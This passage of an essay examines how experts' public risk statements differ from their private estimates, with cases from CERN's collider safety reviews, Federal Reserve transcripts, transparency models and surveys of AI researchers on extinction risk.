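CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, later made such wording a policy for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Elizabeth Kolbert reported in *The New Yorker* in May 2007 that CERN had instructed its officials to describe the probability of the collider destroying the world as zero rather than very small.

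The organisation told its experts which estimate to announce, which is unusually direct evidence of a gap between their public statements and private estimates, but not evidence that they were secretly afraid. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports that people at CERN never doubted the machine's safety. The physicist Michael Peskin wrote in APS Physics that his well-informed colleagues were all planning sabbaticals in Geneva and none were moving to Melbourne. Those plans are weak evidence of confidence, since Melbourne would be no safer from a black hole that swallowed the planet, but they fit everything else known about what the experts thought.

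Francesco Calogero, the best-known insider to complain about the physicists' lack of candour, wrote in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2000) that he trusted the experts' judgement that the Brookhaven experiment was safe. But many friends and colleagues with whom he had discussed it privately seemed to him "more concerned with the public relations impact" of what people said than with objectivity. Some of them dismissed the subject with jokes, although they wanted outsiders to oversee biologists who manipulated genes.

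Calogero saw the same attitude in published work. Three physicists associated with CERN had calculated that the RHIC's chance of producing a dangerous strangelet was at most 1 in 500 million per year. They wrote that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Calogero suggested the less soothing wording that a catastrophe might emerge on a timescale of at least about a hundred million years. With six billion people alive, the physicists' upper limit would allow up to 12 expected deaths a year, though the true risk could have been zero. But the limit did not hold if strangelets lasted long enough to destroy the Earth but not long enough to drift through space into a star.

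A panel appointed by Brookhaven also had to withdraw a claim. It first argued that if strangelets were dangerous, natural collisions on the Moon would already have destroyed the Moon. The CERN group replied that a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and would probably break up, whereas one made in the collider could be almost at rest. The panel's revised report dropped the claim that such collisions gave "ample reassurance" and relied mainly on theory.

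The safety case for the LHC also changed several times, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, recounts:

| Year | Argument or finding |
| --- | --- |
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole |
| 2001 | If space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second |
| 2003 | Any such black hole would evaporate almost at once |
| 2004 | A physicist whose work had supported evaporation calls it an open question |
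| 2008 | Certain dense stars have survived similar collisions, so the LHC is safe |

In the 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano admitted that black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth, so the planet's survival didn't prove the collider safe. Their argument depended instead on the survival of eight white dwarf stars. CERN's safety group relied on their paper but cited the Earth's survival as proof. Johnson found that CERN's description of the danger changed from "insignificant" to "impossible" as the assurance moved up its hierarchy. An engineer's risk estimate can likewise shrink as it passes through layers of management.

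John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on the safety report, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion", according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). This suggests that his reassurances were sincere. It also means that outsiders learn little from the reviews, because they could reach only one conclusion.

### When "zero" misleads less than a tiny number

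Physicists have a reasonable defence for calling a risk "zero". In quantum physics, almost anything has some probability, so a scrupulous physicist can't rule out even absurd events. *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator* (2008) quotes Nima Arkani-Hamed telling *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". He thought the fears had no merit, but a listener could take his answer as an admission of real danger.

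Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays are collected at Read the Sequences, argues that nobody can feel how small such probabilities are. He also noticed that people will give up a belief if its probability is zero but keep it if its probability is only tiny. Some go further, like the sociologist Lloyd Lueptow, who argued in *eSkeptic* that the only acceptable risk of destroying the Earth was zero. That rule would require stopping the collider even over a risk of one in a trillion trillion.

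Suppose a physicist privately puts the risk at 1 in 10¹⁵ but publicly calls it "very small", and a listener takes that to mean 1 in 10,000. The listener's estimate is then 100 billion times the physicist's. Saying "zero" would be false, but it would leave the listener much closer to the physicist's estimate.

How much the remaining error matters depends on the size of the risk. The American judge Richard Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he considered very conservative. At that value, avoiding a risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ is worth 60 cents, so rounding it to zero does no harm. But avoiding the risk Posner assumed for the RHIC, 1 in 10 million a year, would be worth $60 million a year.

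The calculation also has to allow for the experts being wrong. A physicist told a reporter for Boing Boing (2008) that the LHC had a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of causing a disaster, while a man had a 1 in 10¹¹ chance of suddenly evaporating as he shaved. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is

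P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it does, the combined probability is 1 in 10 billion. That is a billion times the physicist's figure, though on Posner's valuation it would still be worth only $60,000 to avoid. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for providing several independent arguments, which reduce the danger of a flaw. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, only the conclusion that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever".

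Saying the risk is "zero" is hard to justify if a true statement would work as well. In Preposterous Universe's *Talking About LHC Safety* (2008), for example, the physicist Sean Carroll pointed out that nobody can be absolutely sure a jar of tomato sauce doesn't contain a mutant virus that will wipe out humanity, but people open the jar anyway. Comparisons like this probably help, since the public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when surveys changed the format and gave examples of rare deaths.

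Flat reassurance can also fail. A reporter for LA Weekly who expected Brookhaven to settle her concerns found something "disquieting" in an email stating that the laboratory certainly did not wish to destroy the Earth. Under an earlier post at Preposterous Universe, a commenter who claimed to be a behavioural scientist advised physicists to say the risk was zero if that was what they meant, but to be more patient with the public if even one respected scientist disagreed. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that "zero" reassures people best when they hear no dissent.

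### Would people panic?

Officials also often justify withholding bad news by saying that people would panic and hurt themselves or others. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, in *Elites and Panic* (2008), found little support for this in disaster research. People caught in fires, floods and explosions usually help one another and leave in a fairly orderly way. Clarke and Chess argue that researchers should pay more attention to people in authority, who may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the mayor of New Orleans took about 1,500 police officers off search and rescue to stop looting, amid reports of violence that were often exaggerated.

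However, people can overreact without panicking. During the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That was a few thousand people, but roughly 140,000 left. They had heard contradictory statements from the company and the authorities, so leaving was a sensible precaution for many of them. Even so, an unnecessary evacuation can injure frail people and separate families, and planners are right to count those harms.

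Panic in this sense was hardly the danger at the colliders, since nobody could have fled from a black hole. But the alarm did cause distress, and Cartlidge reports that people telephoned CERN in tears. Alarm could also affect physicists. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recounts that after an earlier scare the FBI put two physicists who had reviewed accelerator experiments on its Unabomber watch list, presumably as possible targets of the bombs he was sending to scientists.

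Physicists also feared losing their machines. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a much larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it. Mangano later told a conference that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". If this was the main worry, physicists were reassuring the public more to protect physics from voters than to prevent panic. They may sincerely think that reassurance benefits both physics and the public, but that argument assumes the public would make the wrong decision if it knew the facts.

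Calogero partly accepted that premise. He thought an alarmed public might press for irrational decisions and obstruct good science, and he allowed public-relations staff some "minimisation" of dangers. But he wanted scientists to be completely candid. He argued that muting their debates makes silly mistakes more likely, and the exchange between the Brookhaven and CERN groups had just shown that open criticism finds such mistakes. He also argued that if people come to suspect scientists of being less than truthful, they will stop listening when scientific advice is most useful. His allowance for public-relations staff is hard to reconcile with this concern about trust, because few people who read a laboratory's press release will distinguish those staff from the laboratory's scientists.

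### What experts owe their audience

Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer discuss the 2007 sea-level projection in *The Ethics of Scientific Communication Under Uncertainty* (2014). They start from the premise that policymakers need scientists' estimates and usually can't produce their own. An incomplete estimate can lead policymakers to underestimate a danger even if every figure in it is correct. The three conclude that scientists should follow five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how they reached their judgement, and a clear statement of how uncertain it is.

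These principles can conflict. A range of 18 to 59 centimetres is precise, but it isn't very relevant to someone building a sea wall, who needs to know how bad things could get. Keohane and colleagues consider some of the principles valuable in themselves and others means that scientists may trade off against one another. They want scientists to make those trade-offs on principle instead of improvising. On this view, the panel could have given a vaguer upper figure, but CERN would struggle to justify telling its staff to say the risk is zero.

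The philosopher Stephen John disagrees with the usual demand for openness and sincerity in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018). His case against openness runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists should speak to the public in ways that lead people to believe well-supported claims.
2. Many people have a false picture of how science works, and expect it to be free of quarrels and awkward compromises.
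3. If they see how scientists really work, they may stop trusting claims that deserve trust.
4. Openness can therefore defeat the purpose of speaking to the public.

For example, the emails that hackers took from British climate researchers in 2009 made ordinary scientific arguments look like a conspiracy to many readers, although the evidence for warming hadn't changed.

John objects to requiring sincerity on the grounds that the public needs to know what meets a scientific community's standards, whatever the speaker personally believes. A scientist with private doubts about a well-established result should still report the result. By the same reasoning, the engineer may keep her 81% to herself and report only that she found no significant increase.

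This works better for climate science than for unprecedented catastrophes. When a field has established very little, an expert who sets aside her personal judgement has almost nothing to report, and the public may take her silence as reassurance. She could avoid this by saying, "We haven't established that the design is worse, but I think it probably is." John's premise about trust also assumes that the public won't find out what scientists withheld, but the 2009 emails show that it may.

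If good consequences can excuse a reassuring falsehood, they might also excuse an alarming one. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists have to include all their doubts but need "scary scenarios" and simple statements to win public support. His critics quoted this as permission to exaggerate. Brysse and colleagues point out that he also said he hoped scientists could be both effective and honest. Douglas's rule excludes both exaggeration and false reassurance, because a claim's good consequences are not evidence that it is true.

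### Tact and courage about AI

Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction support modest rules in public because they think stronger ones have no chance. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked this approach in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had heard many people reason that stopping the development of human-level AI would be best but was infeasible, and that asking for it would make them look extreme. These people concluded that they should be tactical without telling outright lies.

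Leahy and Alfour argue that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends. This is broader than the traditional definition of a lie, but their moral objection doesn't depend on the definition, because misleading a minister about extinction would be a serious wrong whether or not it counts as lying. They also argue that the tactic defeats itself. If everyone who wants a halt asks for something milder, a halt looks extreme because nobody is asking for it.

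Holden Karnofsky showed that people can make moderate proposals and still be candid. In *We're Not Ready*, published the same month, he defended policies under which AI companies promise safeguards as their models become more capable. He also wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now.

A defender of tact can reply that a listener who finds an estimate absurd may ignore everything else the speaker says. Suppose an adviser privately puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%. A minister will require safety tests if he believes the risk is at least 5%, and also seek an international pause if he believes it is at least 20%. If she says "at least 5%", there is a 60% chance that he believes her. If she says "30%", there is only a 30% chance that he believes her, and otherwise he dismisses her entirely.

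| What the adviser says | Chance of safety tests | Chance that he also seeks a pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "At least 5%" | 60% | 0% |
| "30%" | 30% | 30% |

Understating the risk does more good than stating it in full only if the tests are worth more than the attempt at a pause. An adviser who thinks testing would remove most of the danger has a decent case for understating it, but one who thinks only a pause would help should say 30%. If ten advisers who privately believe 30% all tell the minister "at least 5%", he may never seek a pause, and an eleventh who says 30% will look like a crank.

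Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether frankness puts listeners off. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people notice when a speaker is embarrassed by what she believes and take it as a sign that the belief is shameful. If she presents the danger as a serious and sensible concern, they are more likely to treat it as one. In the example, an adviser who said "30%" without apologising might therefore have a better than 30% chance of convincing the minister.

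Soares cites the warm reception of his and Yudkowsky's very blunt book on AI among readers outside the field, including people who had worked in national security. This is some evidence that important people will listen to a frank warning, but readers who found the book ridiculous were unlikely to endorse it. A fairer test would give similar officials either a mild or a blunt version of the same warning and compare what they believed afterwards.

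The advice to say what one believes also applies to people who think the danger is small. They may need as much courage to say so among worried colleagues as Soares needs to tell a senator that everyone could die.

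## Anonymous surveys, recorded meetings and the size of the gap

Researchers can't observe an expert's private estimate, so they have to estimate indirectly how far it differs from her public one. They can ask her anonymously, pay her to be accurate, or wait until someone releases a record of what she told her colleagues.

### Changing who sees the answer

The simplest method, which Braghieri used on students, is to have a randomly chosen group answer anonymously while the rest answer to an audience. Because assignment is random, the two groups should have similar private estimates on average.

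Suppose AI researchers give an average extinction risk of 9% anonymously and 6% under their own names. The average gap is three percentage points, but individual gaps could be much larger. Half the researchers might lower their estimates by ten points in public, while the other half, at companies where it is awkward to doubt the risk, raise theirs by four.

The experiment would also need a lot of people because experts disagree so much. If their estimates typically differ from the average by 20 points, a researcher would need about 700 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap.

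Anonymity doesn't remove every reason to misreport. A respondent who wants strict regulation can enter a 50% chance of catastrophe to raise the average that newspapers will print, without having to defend her answer. The only woman on a five-person safety team may also doubt that her answers are anonymous after stating her job and sex.

The closest thing to evidence on AI experts is a reader's guess about *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which polled people working on long-term AI risk. The reader suggested that its estimates may have been higher than expected because lower estimates are more likely to be made public elsewhere. The reader also suggested noise and the influence of knowing who ran the survey. The first explanation is plausible, but only an experiment could separate it from the others.

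A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researcher. Half the experts see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper last month", and report how many are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same four plus "I think AI is more than 10% likely to cause human extinction". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, about 40% of the second group agree with the added statement. If only 25% of similar experts admit to that view when asked directly, about 15% are hiding it.

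This protection makes the result much less precise. With 500 people seeing each list and answers that typically vary by one statement, the margin of error on the 40% is about 12 percentage points, compared with three for asking 1,000 people directly. A researcher could barely distinguish 15% hiding their view from nobody hiding it. She would also learn only how many people's estimates exceed 10%, not by how much. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on AI researchers' risk estimates.

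### Paying for accuracy

Forecasting tournaments often use a scoring rule that rewards people for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster starts with $100 and loses $100 times the square of her error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If her private estimate is 10% and she reports it, her expected loss is

0.1 × $81 + 0.9 × $1 = $9.00.

If she reports 1% instead, her expected loss rises by 81 cents to $9.81, which won't persuade anyone who fears for her job to be honest. For rarer events, the reward for honesty almost disappears. An expert who privately believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% understates it by a factor of ten and adds less than a cent to her expected loss.

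A rule that pays experts for accurate forecasts cannot pay anyone after extinction, so some methods compare experts' answers with each other instead of with the outcome. The simplest pays each expert for predicting the group's median answer. But an expert who wrongly believes that her colleagues are unworried would expect to earn the most by reporting a low number. The payments would therefore reinforce pluralistic ignorance, in which experts misjudge each other's views.

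Drazen Prelec proposed a cleverer version in 2004. Experts give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the highest rewards go to answers that are more common than people predicted. Ten researchers who privately believe the risk is 20%, but expect one another to say 1%, will earn money if they all report 20%, because that answer will be more common than they predicted. But Prelec's proof requires many respondents who share the same starting beliefs, and honest reporting is only one of the equilibria.

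Even a perfect payment scheme needs a well-specified question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe involving AI was five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. An expert who imagines rapid progress in one setting and slow progress in another could therefore give answers that differ fivefold without hiding anything.

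### Transcripts that the speakers didn't know about

Meeting records released later avoid some of these difficulties, because the experts were doing their jobs and not answering a survey. But experts may also hold back in front of colleagues, and an expert who knows she is being recorded may be as careful in a meeting as she is in public. The US Federal Reserve is an unusually good case because its officials believed for years that nobody would read a full record of what they said.

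The Federal Open Market Committee, or FOMC, sets American interest rates. Its members knew that staff taped meetings to help write the minutes, but most thought the tapes were then erased. In fact, the staff had kept typed transcripts since the 1970s. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged the transcripts under pressure from the House Banking Committee. The FOMC agreed to publish the old transcripts and later decided to publish future ones too, five years after each meeting.

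Greenspan had told Congress that members tested new ideas in free discussion, rejected many of them and often changed their minds. He feared that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Ellen Meade, an economist who had worked at the Federal Reserve, used the transcripts to compare what members said with how they voted. She reported in 2005 that they voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals about 30% of the time but voted against them only about 7.5% of the time, so about three quarters of the disagreement did not appear in the public votes.

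A member can argue for a higher rate, lose the argument and reasonably vote for the compromise, so the gap doesn't mean that three quarters of the dissenters were insincere. But the low number of dissenting votes also reflects pressure. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes newer data in which the decision followed the chair's preferred rate change almost one-for-one, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. One reason members rarely dissented in public was that doing so seemed to hurt them.

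Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the events of 1993 to test whether publicity discourages frank discussion. They read the transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal. Members became less likely to voice disagreement once they knew that others would read their words. A 2004 version of the paper found the effect in opinions about both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's indication of where rates might go next.

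Members might have disagreed less after 1993 because the economy had become easier to interpret, or because Greenspan's successes had won them over. To separate these explanations from the effect of publicity, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared members with each other. Publicity should affect new members more than veterans, because new members still have reputations to make, whereas a calmer economy should affect both groups.

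The researchers used the transcripts of all 149 meetings of Greenspan's chairmanship, from 1987 to 2006, and concentrated on the four years on either side of the change. Reading for tone by hand would have been slow and subjective, so they used an algorithm that sorted words into 40 topics based on which words tended to occur together. They could then measure how many topics each member covered, how often they cited figures, and how closely their choice of topics followed Greenspan's.

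They found both more preparation and more conformity. Each meeting had a discussion of the economy, then one about what to do with interest rates. After 1993, inexperienced members covered more topics and cited more data in the economic discussion, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the interest-rate discussion, they spoke up less often and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. LSE's 2015 piece on the same research is titled *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed though sterile internal debate*.

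Hansen and his colleagues also tried to judge which effect was larger. They measured a member's influence by whether others later took up the topics that member had raised, and found that inexperienced members became more influential after 1993. They concluded that the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity. This measure is indirect, because people can take up a topic without learning anything from it, and it misses objections that nobody raised.

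Members may also have moved their frank discussions out of the recorded meetings. If they argued by telephone the day before and then read prepared remarks, the transcripts would show less disagreement even if members were as honest with each other as before. Some economists think this happened, and data on how members spoke and voted are consistent with it.

In either case, publication made the transcripts weaker evidence of private views. For meetings before 1993, a researcher can treat the difference between what members said in the room and how they voted as a gap between private and public views. In later meetings, a smaller difference might only mean that members had become more guarded in private. This problem is probably worse for leaked messages from AI companies, since FOMC members at least expected that no one would read the transcripts for five years.

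### Why publicity can make a committee less informative

Andrea Prat showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that letting the public see the results of advice encourages experts to get it right, but letting the public see the advice before the results are known can encourage experts to say whatever a competent expert would usually say.

Suppose 90% of reactors are safe. Half of all inspectors are able and always find the truth, while the other half guess "safe" or "dangerous" at random. If everyone reports honestly, able inspectors say "dangerous" 10% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time. An inspector who says "dangerous" then has a 17% chance of being able, and one who says "safe" has a 64% chance. If her promotion is decided before anyone learns how the reactor performs, she improves her chances by saying "safe", whatever she found.

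Gilat Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007) gives a reason why publishing votes might have the opposite effect. Like a bold forecast, a vote against conventional wisdom can signal ability if members know how able they are, and less able members may copy it to impress the public. When votes are secret, the public sees only the committee's decision, and members lean towards whichever option the voting rule favours. If closing a reactor requires a large majority, for example, they vote against closure more often than their evidence justifies.

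So publicity could produce too many alarming votes or too few. Levy also finds that secret voting can lead to better decisions than public voting under the right voting rule. The new members' move toward Greenspan fits Prat's theory better than Levy's.

Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes tested the effect of publicity in a laboratory, where they knew what each committee member had learned. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), members received private information of differing quality, discussed it and voted. They earned more if an observer thought them competent. In one version the observer saw only the final decision, in another the individual votes as well, and in a third the discussion too.

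Publicity made members worse at combining what they knew, both when they talked and when they voted, and committees' error rates differed sharply from those under secrecy. Subjects revealed more than the theory predicted, much like the senders in Cai and Wang's experiment. This experiment is cleaner evidence than the transcripts because researchers know what information each member privately had. But its subjects couldn't prepare better for a public meeting, as the Federal Reserve's new members apparently did, so it leaves out the main benefit of publicity.

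### Publishing the number of conflicts without the names

Many safety panels include people with a stake in the answer, such as a reactor expert who consults for the industry. The usual remedy is to publish each member's interests. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) compares this with hiding everyone's interests and with publishing only how many members lean each way.

In their model, each expert receives evidence that a technology is safe or that it is dangerous. She also leans towards one answer because of a financial tie, an employer's position or a long-held view. Going against that leaning harms her personally, and the harm is greater for some experts than for others. Each expert files a sealed, signed report. The panel then publishes the reports and whatever the policy allows about the experts' leanings. Eventually people find out whether the technology is safe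 and revise their opinion of each expert's ability.

Disclosing experts' conflicts of interest gives them an excuse for being wrong. If everyone knows that an expert consults for the reactor company and she wrongly says "safe", people blame her consulting work and hardly change their opinion of her ability. She therefore has little to gain by following her evidence when it points to danger. Hiding the conflicts removes the excuse but makes the reports hard to interpret, since seven votes for "safe" may mean only that seven experts consult for the industry.

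Publishing the number solves both problems. Suppose six members of a panel of ten say "dangerous". If only four lean toward "dangerous", at least two members went against their leanings to say it, which is strong evidence of danger. If eight lean toward "dangerous", at least two went against their leanings to say "safe". In the model, a reader needs only those two totals to estimate the risk. The names would only help her judge the individual experts.

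Publishing the number also gives experts the strongest reason to be honest. When almost everyone repeats their leaning, the reputational reward for following contrary evidence is four times as large if all conflicts are hidden as it is if each is named, because named conflicts give experts an excuse. Publishing the number makes the reward five times as large as naming each conflict, because readers can now notice a mismatch. If 40 members of a large panel lean towards "dangerous" but 41 say it, someone has gone against their leaning, and this changes what readers infer about everyone who signed a report.

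Even a difference as small as that between 4 and 5 can determine whether any experts report honestly. Suppose readers expect a small share of experts, x, to follow evidence that contradicts their leanings. The larger they expect this share to be, the more a report reveals about ability, and the greater the reward for being right. In the example below, secrecy makes honesty worthwhile for a share of 0.90x.

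| What the panel publishes about leanings | Relative reward for honesty | Share of experts for whom honesty is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each member's leaning | 1 | about 0.23x |
| Nothing | 4 | 0.90x |
| The number leaning each way | 5 | about 1.13x |

Under secrecy or when names are published, fewer experts are willing to be honest than readers expect, so expectations fall until everyone repeats their leaning. Slightly more are willing than readers expect when the number is published, so a little honesty can sustain itself. But everyone repeating their leaning is still an equilibrium in that case, so publishing the number doesn't guarantee honesty.

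Lukyanov and Salakhov show that only the number works when the secrecy figure, 0.90 in the table, is above 0.8 and below a limit that depends on how good the evidence is. The limit is 0.96 if experts' evidence is right 60% of the time on average. It falls to 0.8 when the evidence is right about 72% of the time, and beyond that accuracy no secrecy figure meets both conditions. The result therefore suits subjects with weak evidence, including most catastrophic risks.

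The ratio depends on the assumptions that the panel is large, the two leanings are equally common, and each expert's leaning is independent of the others'. The other assumptions are that experts don't know how able they are, can't see the number before they report, and care about their reputation for ability but not about what the reader decides.

Two other assumptions are harder to satisfy for AI. The first is that the public doesn't already know which way each expert leans, but anyone can look up who works at Anthropic. The policy might still help with interests that outsiders can't see, such as shares or consulting contracts. The second, which the model's main results depend on, is that the truth eventually comes out while people are still around to judge the experts. Lukyanov and Salakhov find that publishing the number can create some accountability even without the second assumption,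 but this result is much more limited. They don't claim that any institution uses exactly this policy.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

AI researchers can answer a survey more privately than they can speak on a panel, and several surveys have included questions about catastrophe. The best known is by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of those who answered put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more.

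*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 AI models the same question, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. Many people quote the result as the opinion of all 2,778 respondents, but AI Impacts randomly gave others different versions. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to it was 10%, double the 5% for the original question, even though this narrower outcome can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI of any kind. A gap of the same size between public and anonymous answers would therefore mean little unless the wording was identical.

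Researchers at University College London found much less alarm when they asked a very different question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Most (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

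The two results are compatible. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities because they think such questions imply that researchers have privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain they are. But they didn't ask how large researchers think the risk is, so their results can't show whether researchers understate it in public.

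The definition of a catastrophe matters just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe could mean either over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a bad cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Like the July open letter on pacing, the survey result shows a policy preference and doesn't reveal anyone's private estimate of the risk.

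### Who answers

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't respond. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and roughly 14% took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%. A low response rate can make the results badly misleading, but only if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

Suppose half of the respondents to a survey put the risk of extinction above 10%. The true share among all the researchers invited is a third if worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, and two thirds if they are half as likely. The responses alone can't show which group was more likely to reply.

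Some sceptics did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading AI Impacts' questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face didn't respond because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups that campaign on existential risk. Grace replied that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction. She has since answered objections to the survey's methods at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

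Selection can be much stronger at small gatherings. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, had them read memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and then polled them. Even if the respondents were sincere, their average answer would be weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

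### Company staff and academics

Jacob Coxon's claim was about people inside AI companies, so a survey that separated them from academics would be especially useful. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to doing this. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) replied. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that had also hosted him.

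Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

On the first two statements, people in industry seem slightly less worried than academics, the reverse of what Coxon's account might suggest. But the industry averages are all consistent with a group of just 14 people, and the safety researchers' averages with a group of seven. With so few people, the difference of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be chance, and only the safety researchers clearly differ from the other groups. "Industry" also covers any engineer who works on machine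 learning, and the answers of someone who predicts sales for a supermarket chain would be weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe.

Smaller and less formal evidence suggests that people at the leading companies expect more dramatic change than academics do. In interviews with 25 prominent researchers in 2025, the academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes the same division at an event in October 2026 and traces the academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. If academics avoid speculation to protect their reputations, their public estimates may be lower than their private ones. But they may equally have learned from the AI winters that dramatic predictions are usually wrong, in which case their caution is sincere.

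### The comparison that is missing

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several public estimates that researchers gave that year. Evan Hubinger said more than 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures are roughly 2 to 14 times the anonymous median of 5%, but that difference alone isn't enough to show that experts exaggerate in public.

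That conclusion would be wrong because these are different people answering different questions in different years. Those who volunteer a figure to reporters are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the experts' forecasts similarly fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may be exaggerating, but they may also know more or sincerely disagree.

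No published study appears to have compared the same AI experts' public and anonymous estimates of the same risk, so the size and direction of the gap among AI researchers are unknown.

Detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,400 people if a study compares two separate groups, mostly because experts disagree with one another so much. Asking each person twice removes that disagreement from the comparison. If the difference between a person's two answers typically varies by five points from person to person, about 22 people would be enough.

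The difficulty is getting honest answers from those 22. Someone who has just given 5% under her own name may repeat it anonymously to be consistent, so the researcher should ask for the anonymous answer first and wait a few weeks before asking for the public one. The researcher also needs a way, which the experts trust, to match the two answers without learning whose they are. An AI company could run the study on its own staff, but the employees with the most to hide would have the least reason to believe its promise of anonymity.
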